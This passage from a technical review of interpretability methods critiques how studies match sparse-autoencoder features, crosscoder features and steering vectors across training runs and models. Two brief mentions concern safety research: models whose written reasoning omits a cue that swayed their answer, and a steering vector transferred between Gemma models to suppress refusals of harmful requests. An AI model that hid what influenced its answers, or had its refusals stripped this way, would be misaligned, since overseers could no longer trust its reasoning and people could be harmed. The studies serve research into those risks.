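Ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed more than archetypal ones, so the shared start was enough to produce the reported stability. The image experiment used only one class of pictures, rabbits, and the language experiment used only one layer. Brzozowski and Chung also did not search for better training settings. Their result counts against Fel and colleagues' explanation for the stability, but it doesn't rule out other benefits of archetypal SAEs.

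They recommend tracking the similarity between runs throughout training. When the runs start from different random weights, rising similarity shows that the data are leading them to a common solution. In an experiment on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, archetypal SAEs with separate random starts began with an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.12, close to the value for random directions. After 50 million tokens it had reached 0.65, while ordinary TopK SAEs had reached 0.83. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start had a similarity of 1 throughout, so there was no convergence to observe.

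Brzozowski and Chung also found that cluster centres, like uncentred activations, have a common mean that inflates the cosines between them. The average cosine between different centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2, and it fell to almost exactly zero in both after they subtracted the mean. Any SAE whose decoder vectors stay close to such centres will therefore look more reproducible than it is. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would remove the common mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

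## Features compared between different models by what activates them

Feature vectors from different models can be compared only after fitting a map between their vector spaces, which introduces its own errors. Most studies therefore correlate how strongly each feature activates on each token of the same text instead. This is simplest when both models split text into the same tokens.

### The maximum pairwise correlation

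*Towards Universality*, from 2024, is an early example. It compares the transformer Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same collection of text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text, correlated every Pythia feature with every Mamba feature, and kept the highest value for each Pythia feature:

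ρᵢ = maxⱼ r(uᵢ, vⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the profile of Pythia feature i, vⱼ is the profile of Mamba feature j, and r is Pearson's correlation. The result is the maximum pairwise correlation. As with any nearest-neighbour rule, several features can share a partner, and the values differ when the search starts from the other model.

To find out how high the average could reasonably get, the researchers repeated the search on two easier comparisons.

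| Where the candidates for each Pythia feature come from | What differs | Average maximum correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | SAE and model training | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Mamba's average is 0.26 below a perfect 1, but 0.19 of that gap appears even when only the SAEs differ, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02. This is good evidence that architecture matters little for these features. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, because its 24 layers provide twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12, and extra candidates can raise the maximum but not lower it.

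As a lower baseline, the researchers compared the two models' neurons and found almost no similarity. This supports using SAE features instead of neurons, but it doesn't show how high unrelated SAE features would score, because neurons are not sparse. Measuring that would require repeating the search with the text shuffled for one model, which the study doesn't include.

More than 30% of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with some Mamba feature. Most pairs with correlations near 1 were simple, such as features active on one punctuation mark or word ending. More complex pairs mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features had the same theme, because one was more strongly active on some examples and its partner on others. Suppose that two features are active on exactly the same small fraction of tokens, but that their strengths on those tokens are unrelated, each with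 mean m and standard deviation s. Their correlation is then about

m² / (m² + s²)

which is only 0.5 if s equals m. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore keep the simple features and reject many complex ones that do correspond. Below about 0.2, most features had no recognisable pattern at all.

The researchers allow for this by subtracting each feature's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. A complex feature whose best correlation is 0.5 in both models has a difference of 0, so it counts as having survived the change of architecture. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of the features.

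### Chance correlations between sparse features

Two sparse features can look alike by chance in two ways, one of which affects only the cosine. Suppose that two features are simply on or off, and that they are independently active on fractions p and q of N tokens. They are both active on about Npq tokens, and their profiles have lengths √(Np) and √(Nq), so the cosine between the profiles is about

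Npq / √(Np · Nq) = √(pq)

Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens have a cosine of only 0.01. But recording only whether a feature is active somewhere in a text makes every feature look much more common. A feature that is independently active on 1% of tokens appears in about 87% of texts with 200 tokens, so two unrelated features would have a cosine of 0.87. Pearson's correlation stays near 0 because it subtracts each feature's average.

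Centring doesn't protect against coincidences between rare features. If two on-off features are each active on two tokens in a million, and they share one of those tokens, their correlation is

(1 − 4/N) / (2 − 4/N) ≈ 0.5

A given pair has only about a 4 in a million chance of having a correlation of 0.5. Nearly all pairs have a correlation of zero and a few have 0.5, so the distribution is far from normal. The usual standard deviation for a correlation, 1/√N, is correct and equals 0.001 here, but assuming a normal distribution with that standard deviation would make a value of 0.5 look impossible.

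A search over many candidates makes these coincidences common. *Towards Universality* searches 589,824 Mamba features. If a tenth of them were active on exactly two tokens, an unrelated Pythia feature that was also active on two tokens would have a 21% chance of a correlation of about 0.5 with at least one of them. Unequal coefficients can raise the correlation further. If each feature has coefficients of 3 and 1 on its two tokens, and both have the 3 on the shared token, the correlation is 9/10.

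Requiring a minimum number of active tokens prevents most chance matches. If two on-off features are each active on 100 tokens in a million, they need to share about 50 of those tokens to reach a similarity of 0.5, while independent features would share 0.01 tokens on average. Researchers can also shuffle whole texts for one model and repeat the search to estimate separate chance levels for rare and common features. Shuffling whole texts preserves a feature's tendency to be active several times in one text.

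### Do paired features also have similar arrangements?

Features that activate on the same tokens could still be arranged differently in the two models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a group of features has a similar geometry in both. The paper paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most, then compared the paired features' decoder vectors as two sets, one from each model.

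The comparison used two scores that don't require shared coordinates. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the combinations of those directions that correlate most strongly across the paired features, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the features in each model and computes the rank correlation of the two lists.

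Before scoring, Lan and colleagues dropped features whose strongest activity included punctuation, spaces or line breaks. They also dropped pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, pairs that shared a feature with another pair, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1. Typically about 20% of the pairs were left. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the remaining pairs had an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. When the researchers paired the same features at random, the scores averaged 0.009 and 0.0004.

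The p-values come from comparing the real pairing of features with about 100 random pairings. For most pairs of layers after the first, the real pairing scored higher than all or nearly all of the random ones. This shows that features active on the same tokens also tend to occupy corresponding places in the two spaces. The test isn't circular, because the pairing used only activations and the scores used only decoder vectors.

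The random pairings start from features that have already passed the filters, so the p-value is calculated without the four-fifths of pairs that the filters removed. A low p-value therefore doesn't show how much of the two dictionaries corresponds. The filters also affect the score. In a comparison of two SAEs on one small model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while filtering on randomly chosen words left it at 0.73. In one comparison of Pythia layers, removing pairs with a shared partner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

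A low p-value also doesn't show that individual pairs are right. If the procedure paired every weekday in one model with the following weekday in the other, the two sets could still have nearly the same geometry and score far above a random pairing that mixed weekdays with emotions and countries. Lan and colleagues also ran a stricter test that shuffled pairs only within a category. For 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 with the real pairing and averaged 0.15 with shuffled ones. For 21 country features in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.39 against 0.17, with a p-value of 0.07. Small groups have higher chance scores because SVCCA fits its combinations to the data, and a few pairs are easier to fit even when they are random.

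The amount of text is a further weakness. The main comparisons used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, so coincidences between rare features are much more likely than with a million. Suppose again that a tenth of 32,768 candidates are active on exactly two tokens, this time out of 30,000. An unrelated feature that is active on two tokens would have a 35% chance of sharing one with at least one of them. The rule about common top words wouldn't necessarily remove the pair, since both features are active on the same word. Such pairs should lower the geometric scores rather than raise them, so they don't explain the low p-values, but they make the list of pairs less reliable. (Results for the Pythia models were similar with 90,000 tokens.)

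Lan and colleagues also found that the scores depend heavily on how well the SAEs were trained. They trained two SAEs on Pythia-70m from different seeds, with only 100 million tokens each, and the pair had an average SVCCA of 0.376 on matching layers. Two different Gemma models scored higher than this, using SAEs from Google DeepMind.

### A test that repeats the search

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) tested whether different models' sparse features are independent. Their baseline includes the search for matching features. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on language models, text embedding models and image models. Each model turned a captioned photograph, or its caption, into a single vector, so tokens did not have to correspond between models.

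Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the tables of coefficients from two models, with one row per item and one column per feature. The test statistic is

max over Π of ⟨Z₁, Z₂Π⟩ / (‖Z₁‖ ‖Z₂‖)

where Π reorders the columns of Z₂, the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The maximum is the best one-to-one pairing, like the one that the Hungarian algorithm finds, and the statistic is a single cosine for the two whole tables. For the baseline, the researchers shuffled the items of one model and searched for the best pairing again.

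The statistic is an uncentred cosine, so non-negative coefficients raise it even when the features don't correspond. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each feature is active, so the baseline rises by the same amount. Repeating the search also accounts for chance matches among rare features. This makes it a better baseline for the pairing itself than either of the 2024 studies had.

The real value exceeded the shuffled average by thousands of standard deviations, which rules out independence. But the distance in standard deviations is a poor measure of how much the models share. Suppose the shuffled values average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. A real value of 0.30, which is a modest overlap, and one of 0.90, which is nearly complete, would both be thousands of standard deviations above the average (2,000 and 8,000). Bangachev and colleagues also plot the raw values,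 which are more useful for judging the size of the overlap. Neither the raw value nor the distance in standard deviations identifies which features match, and frequent, strongly active features contribute most to both.

### One dictionary for several models

Since 2024, several groups have avoided pairing features by training one dictionary on several models at once, so feature 500 in one model corresponds to feature 500 in another. For each batch, the universal SAE that Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025 computes coefficients from one randomly chosen model's activations and learns to reconstruct every model's activations from those coefficients.

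In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to four language models with different tokenizers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with roughly a billion parameters. They cut the token sequences into stretches that cover the same text in every model and took the activation at the end of each stretch. Each model has its own encoder and decoder vectors. The SAE usually selects the active features using all the models jointly on half of the training steps and using one randomly chosen model on the other half. It is also trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the other models' coefficients.

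With correspondence built in, the question becomes whether every model really uses a shared feature. Ognev and colleagues let each model choose features on its own and count the tokens on which it selects a given feature. From the counts n₁ to n₄ they compute an effective number of models:

N_eff = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)² / (n₁² + n₂² + n₃² + n₄²)

This value is 4 if all the counts are equal and 1 if only one model uses the feature. With counts of 1,000, 100, 100 and 100, it is 1.6, even though the feature is active in all four models. All four models used most SharedSAE features almost equally.

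A feature can be active equally often in two models without matching, because one model could use it for legal texts and the other for recipes. Its activity also has to agree token by token, but this agreement can be misleading if the models choose features together, because a feature is then eligible on the same tokens in every model. If its coefficients are active on the same tokens but have unrelated strengths, their correlation is m²/(m² + s²), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the active strengths. When s is half of m, the correlation is 0.8, which would pass a threshold of 0.7.

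SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when features were selected jointly across models, but lower ones when they were selected separately for each model. With separate selection, Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, and the share of Gemma's variance that SPARC explained fell from 63% to 25%. Studies of shared dictionaries should therefore report correlations from separate selection.

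With separate selection, SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high as those between separately trained SAEs matched afterwards. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on one model each. But its training rewards interchangeable coefficients across models, which partly explains the high correlations. The researchers acknowledge that some of their measures may reflect the training objective, and point out that it never rewarded shared meaning. Among features with clear descriptions, one description for all four models scored about as well as descriptions written for separate SAEs. This supports the claim that a shared dictionary is possible for these models, though it doesn't show that each model would have learned the same features on its own.

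### Relative decoder norm in crosscoders

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for comparing models in 2024, go further and use the same coefficient for both models. The encoder reads both activations together and computes one coefficient f per feature, which then multiplies one decoder vector for each model. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model made from it by further training. Correlating a feature's activity across the models is pointless here, because the coefficients are identical. The usual test compares the lengths, or norms, of the two decoder vectors:

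Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the following ranges.

| Base norm, if the chat norm is 1 | Relative norm Δ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Shared |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | Shared |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | Chat-only |
| 0 | 1.00 | Chat-only |

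A Δ from 0 to 0.1 means a feature is base-only. The ranges depend on the overall scale of the activations, which is larger in the study's chat model. If every chat activation were 25% longer, a feature that mattered equally to both models would have a Δ of 0.6, at the edge of the shared range.

On Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with an L1 penalty gives three well-separated groups of features: base-only, shared and chat-only. Minder and colleagues found that the penalty largely creates the separation that makes the thresholds between these groups look natural. They also found that most of the chat-only features exist in the base model too.

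The first, which they call complete shrinkage, comes from penalising f·(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). Suppose f is 1, a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty weight is 0.6. A decoder norm of b in the base model then gives a loss of (0.3 − b)² + 0.6b, which is lowest at b = 0. A decoder norm of c in the chat model gives a loss of (1 − c)² + 0.6c, which is lowest at c = 0.7. The true strengths would give a Δ of 0.85, which has no label, but the crosscoder gives a Δ of 1, so the feature counts as chat-only. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

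In the other case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with different features. At an activation of 1, a shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1·(1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always activate together also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

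Their correction, latent scaling, measures how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution, f(x)·d_chat, that comes closest to the activations h(x) over many tokens:

β = Σ f(x) · (d_chat·h(x)) / (‖d_chat‖² Σ f(x)²)

The researchers compute β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, they repeat the calculation with the reconstruction errors in place of h(x), which detects shrinkage, and then with the reconstructions, which detects decoupling. They count a feature as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They also checked the ratios against those of shared features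 and varied these thresholds.

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest coefficients across a batch and doesn't penalize the norms. Splitting a shared concept into two features therefore uses two of those coefficients instead of one. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, and it had more chat-specific features than the L1 crosscoder at every cut-off they tried.

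To test whether the labels mattered for behaviour, Minder and colleagues added groups of features to the base model's activations and ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions differed from the chat model's own over the start of each answer. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest, but ranking them by latent scaling picked out a half that did almost as well as the best BatchTopK features. A threshold on decoder norm that is informative for a BatchTopK crosscoder can therefore be misleading for an L1 crosscoder. These results come mainly from the middle layer of one small model, though the researchers saw similar artefacts in Llama 3 models.

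Even a corrected crosscoder can't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active. A direction that was active on questions about people in the base model might be active on questions about the assistant in the chat model. The crosscoder can't represent this as one feature with two patterns of activity, because it has only one coefficient for both models.

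## Whether matched directions have the same effect on a model

A researcher who removes a feature from a model usually wants to change what the model does. A matching feature in a dictionary from another training run is a good substitute only if removing it changes the output in the same way. The cosine between the two decoder vectors isn't enough to show this, but the researcher can test it by removing each feature separately and comparing the results.

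### Removing a feature and its match

Li made this comparison for two twelve-layer image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder vectors to find each feature's match in the other four SAEs, which gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

For each pair, let δ be the change in the final activations when Li removes the original feature at one layer, and δ′ the change when Li removes its match instead. The output error compares the two over 500 images that the SAEs never saw in training:

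Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if its error is at most 0.25. Because the error is squared, this allows δ′ to differ from δ by half of δ's length. If removing the match has the right effect at half the size, the error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and the pair just passes. If the effect is twice as large as it should be, the error is (2 − 1)² = 1, so the pair fails. The same pair can therefore pass with one feature as the original and fail with the other as the original.

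| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share of all 2,560 pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

In all three settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, so the strict rule that Paulo and Belrose use would have accepted all of them. But it would also have accepted many pairs that failed. Of the pairs above both thresholds, 41% failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 21% in SigLIP and 11% at layer 11 of DINOv2.

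Almost no pairs passed in the controls. One control used SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. Another used SAEs trained on artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones. Li ran this control in two settings, and one of the 5,120 pairs passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches between features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed.

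Arbitrary pairs don't pass in the controls, but that doesn't establish 0.25 as the right bound. Li fixed it before measuring the three settings, and nothing in the models makes it a better choice than other values. Changing the bound noticeably changes the share of pairs that pass, but much less than changing the setting does. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5% of pairs would pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. At layer 11, 61% and 75% would.

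Li's experiments don't isolate the reason for the large differences between settings. The SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 average 552 active features per activation, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11, and have the fewest close matches. An edit at layer 6 also passes through more layers than one at layer 11.

### What a decoder cosine of 0.7 allows

Comparing what the two features add to the layer where Li removes them shows why 0.7 is so lenient. On one activation, let the original feature have coefficient f and its match coefficient g. Their decoder vectors, d and d′, have length one and a cosine of c. The squared distance between the two contributions is

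‖g·d′ − f·d‖² = f² + g² − 2fgc

Summing over all activations and dividing by Σf², the original feature's total, gives

1 + Σg²/Σf² − 2c·Σfg/Σf²

Here √(Σg²/Σf²) is r, the ratio of the features' strengths, and Σfg/Σf² equals rρ, where ρ is again the cosine between their coefficients. This gives Li's formula for the layer error:

1 + r² − 2rcρ = (r − cρ)² + 1 − c²ρ²

The squared term on the right can't be negative, so the error is at least 1 − c²ρ². Since ρ can't exceed 1, the error is at least 1 − c². For a decoder cosine of 0.7, that minimum is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, about twice the bound of 0.25. The error is that low only if the two features rise and fall in perfect proportion and the match is 0.7 times as strong as the original. If the match is instead as strong as the original, the error is 0.6.

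| Decoder cosine c | Smallest possible layer error | Activity cosine ρ needed for an error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.51 | Impossible |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | Impossible |
| 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.995 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 |

To meet the bound, the product of c and ρ must be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. Tolerating an error of 0.5 would lower the required product to about 0.71, close to the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. That threshold therefore corresponds to a very loose tolerance, and only if the features' activity agrees perfectly.

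The calculation applies only to the edited layer. Later layers can shrink or enlarge the difference between two contributions, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 could still pass at the output. Li found no such pair in the three settings. In a fourth setting, used to develop the method, 3 of the 1,259 pairs with at least one cosine below 0.7 passed.

### Thresholds that predict the outcome

Li used that fourth setting to find the cosine thresholds that best predict which pairs pass. They were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Li then applied the same thresholds to the other settings, where they misclassified 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs. Requiring both cosines to exceed 0.7 would have misclassified 208, 281 and 226.

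The fitted decoder threshold is far above 0.7, while the fitted encoder threshold is close to 0.7. A possible reason is that two encoder vectors can differ a lot in directions along which activations hardly vary, without changing the coefficients much. Differences between decoder vectors directly change what the feature adds. The fitted rule is also rather strict. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it rejected 53 of the 304 pairs that passed.

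Predicting a pass whenever the layer error is at most 0.25 worked better, with 34, 23 and 34 wrong answers. In a timing test at layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the layer error added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.08 seconds for running the remaining layers for the output test. Li added the layer error, the shuffled matches and the alternative bounds only after seeing the main results, so these analyses are weaker evidence than the planned ones. However, the layer error still outperformed the cosine thresholds on 500 new images and on a second sample of features.

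Li planned three comparisons, and only one clearly succeeded, with matched pairs passing more often than control pairs. In another, Li checked whether the output test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other more than with the cosine rule, by a clear margin. They did in only one setting, by a single pair, and not on the new images. Li could not carry out the third, a comparison of the features' names, because the image collection's object labels fitted too few features.

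The comparison with the cosine rule failed, but with suitable thresholds, two cosines predict the test's outcome nearly as well as repeating the test does. They also rank features well. Of the 640 sampled features, 50, 211 and 368 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs. Picking the same number of features by cosine alone gave nearly the same sets, with at most three features different in any SAE. For this purpose, the problem with the usual procedure is the value of its decoder threshold, not its use of cosines.

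Li found one persistent exception among the pairs with a low layer error. On images not used to select it, its error was 0.178 at the edited layer but 0.451 at the output. A researcher who screens pairs by layer error would accept this match and get a different effect from the one intended.

Most of the failures don't come from another SAE splitting one feature into several. When Li replaced the original feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE, the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. This is consistent with the finding that unstable features occupy a reproducible subspace. If two SAEs divide a plane along different directions, the combination of features in one that matches a feature in the other changes from one activation to the next, so no fixed set of weights can reproduce that feature.

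These pass rates come from image models and from SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on 4,000 images each. The derivation of the layer error doesn't depend on images, so the minimum of 1 − c² holds for any two features with unit-length decoder vectors. The fitted values of 0.96 and 0.71 might be quite different for a language model.

### Steering vectors that agree but do little

A steering vector has no coefficients, so two with the same direction and length have the same effect when added to the same layer of the same model. Published comparisons usually involve cosine similarities well below 1, where similarity in direction only loosely predicts similarity in effect.

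Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. The models write out their reasoning before answering, but they often don't mention the cue even when they choose the answer it suggests. To build steering vectors that make the models mention it, the researchers subtracted the mean activation over reasoning that ignores the cue from the mean over reasoning that acknowledges it. They measured a vector's effect by how much it changed the share of responses that mention the cue.

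For the model Qwen-3.5 9B, Nguyen and colleagues computed one such vector from each of three question sets and one from all three together. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, whereas those between random directions at this width rarely exceed about 0.05. Yet the behavioural effect was close to zero on two of the question sets. On the third, GPQA, 15% of responses began to mention the cue and 10% stopped, so the paper's description of the effect as null is slightly too strong. With 136 questions, that difference of 5 percentage points could easily be chance, although the vectors from the other question sets also gave small increases on GPQA.

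Higher cosines did not predict successful steering any better. Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors from template sentences for four different cues and compared them at a single middle layer. The average cosine was 0.88 in both Gemma-3 4B and Gemma-3 12B. Steering had no reliable effect on the 4B model, but it raised the share of the 12B model's responses that mentioned the cue by up to 28 percentage points. This comparison is rough because they steered at different layers from the one where they measured these cosines. A high cosine between two vectors suggests that both capture the same difference between texts, but the model may not use that difference when it writes.

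In Gemma-3 12B, vectors that were almost perpendicular also had similar effects. Two of the four methods for constructing a vector take differences of means, and the other two adjust a vector until the model becomes likely to produce a chosen text. On the question set MMLU, all four gave increases of 24 to 28 points. On GPQA, the vectors from the two kinds of method had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value, and their effects were again similar. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Nguyen and colleagues report these cosines only for GPQA, where the difference-of-means vector gave an increase of just 6 points. Unrelated vectors are more likely to have similar effects when all the effects are small.

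A vector computed from the third question set, BBH, had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still made the model mention cues more often on MMLU. But Nguyen and colleagues added the BBH vector at layer 3 and the MMLU vector at layer 10. The layers in between could have turned the BBH vector into something much closer to the MMLU vector, which the cosine between the original vectors would not show.

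The experiments don't include steering with random vectors of the same length, which would directly test whether any sufficiently large disturbance has nearly the same effect as these very different directions. The MMLU results suggest that it doesn't, since 29% of responses began to mention the cue and only 3% stopped, whereas a random disturbance should push responses both ways.

### From a small Gemma to a larger one

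Steering vectors from different models have no shared coordinates, so any comparison of their effects also tests the map between the models. Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using activations from ten million tokens. They computed steering vectors in the smaller model, mapped them into the larger one, and compared them with vectors computed directly in the larger model.

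In one test, the vector was meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Bello and colleagues report that the transferred vector had the same effect as the native one over a range of strengths, as rated by GPT-4.1. But each rating averages only 15 responses, so a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The effects of the two vectors could therefore differ substantially without the test detecting it.

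In their other test, they measured how strongly the steered model preferred one answer over the other on multiple-choice questions, with the native vector and with the transferred one. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated for most tasks. These correlations are hard to interpret because both vectors steer the same model. At a strength of zero, the correlation is exactly 1 whatever the vectors are. If the unsteered preferences vary between questions with a standard deviation of 3, and each vector adds its own unrelated changes with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, although the vectors' effects have nothing in common. Subtracting the unsteered preferences before correlating would remove this problem.

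Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant to each transferred vector, even though the constant cancels when a forward map is applied to a difference. Every transferred vector therefore contains the same extra component, whatever the concept. A vector for another concept, transferred the same way, would have been a useful control. They mention that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues on the same question had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

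The steering results matter more than the same paper's linear fit between SAE decoder vectors. The square root of that fit's summed squared errors was about 114. If the 16,384 decoder vectors have length one, as is standard, their squared lengths add up to 16,384, and the fit left 114²/16,384, or 79%, of that total unexplained. Regressing unrelated vectors on 3,584 coordinates would leave 1 − 3,584/16,384, or 78%, so the fit is no better than a fit to noise. Bello and colleagues found much larger errors for random matrices, but perhaps only because those matrices had larger entries.

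### Steering with another model's features

Puri and colleagues carried labelled SAE features from Gemma 2 2B into other models and included random directions as a baseline. They chose ten concepts, such as London or sleeping, and had each steered model continue 32 short prompts. A language model judged whether the concept appeared in each text. Their score is the largest increase in the share of texts containing the concept at any steering strength, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. If the concept appears in 10% of the unsteered texts and in 55% at the best strength, the score is 45/90, or 50%.

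| Steered model | Random direction | Regression map | Correlation map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 40.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 30.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several layers at once | 1.6 | 7.2 | 48.0 | 85.1 |

Taking the best of eleven strengths raises every score, including those for random directions, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The Procrustes scores are too far above the baseline to result from this choice. The functional result also depends heavily on the map, since a researcher who used the same models, concepts and prompts but tried only regression would have concluded that almost nothing transfers.

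Regression may have scored poorly because Puri and colleagues scale each row of the map to length one before applying it. This doesn't change their Procrustes map, whose rows already have that length. In a regression map, the rows for poorly predicted coordinates tend to be short, and scaling them up gives the least reliable coordinates as much influence as the rest. Sadeghi and Becker didn't scale their regression maps this way, and they got good results with them.

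### Held-out words and a shuffled rotation

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses directions defined by their effect. For each word, it finds the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the same position or later. It first computes a matrix J, the derivatives of the final activations with respect to that layer's activations, averaged over many texts. If the model scores a word by the dot product of its final activation with a vector u, the word's direction at the earlier layer is Jᵀu.

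The study fits a rotation between two language models' word directions on 6,000 words and tests it on 300 others that share no stem with them. It compares each rotated direction with the target model's own direction for the word, a random direction, a direction mapped by ridge regression, and one mapped by a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs. The shuffled rotation is a particularly good control because it maps directions into the same part of the target's space but contains no information about which words correspond. If its directions steered the model equally well, the effect would come from adding any direction in an influential part of the space, rather than from the correspondence between words.

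Across language models, the rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the unrestricted linear map. This suggests that stretching and shearing add little for these directions. The 92% figure compares two transferred vectors, so it doesn't measure how either compares with the target model's own direction. If the linear map achieved 50% of that direction's effect, the rotation would achieve 46%.

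Some of the agreement may come from the models' output vocabularies. The study scores how closely two models agree on which words have similar directions, with 1 for perfect agreement. In late layers the average score was 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. But using only each model's final scoring vectors, without the intermediate layers, gave 0.64. Directions tied to single words may also be the easiest to transfer, so the result is weaker evidence about a vector for, say, sycophancy.

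The same method worked between models trained on different kinds of data. In one example, the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a text-only Llama model, rotated into a model that also processes images, made that model describe a photographed dog as an elephant. The study also used fewer than 600 class names to fit rotations between language models and image classifiers. On 120 classes left out of the fit, a word's rotated direction raised the score of the corresponding class above almost all others. The classifiers were trained without any text, so this correspondence can't have come from captions.

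### Detecting a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors for the same concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance under the correct rule. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair.

One reason could be that a probe can use any direction that correlates with the concept, while steering needs a direction that the later layers respond to. In toy model A, the sentiment score has weights (2, 0, 1), so the second coordinate does not affect the output. If positive reviews raised that coordinate, a probe could detect sentiment from it accurately, but adding to it would change nothing. A map that is accurate on the second coordinate and poor on the first would transfer this probe almost perfectly but leave steering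 with little effect.

Sadeghi and Becker also set thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 in advance for judging the results, and these left nine of the twelve combinations undecided. After moving from cosines to effects, they still had to choose cutoffs. They report the retained shares themselves, which are more informative than the verdicts would have been.

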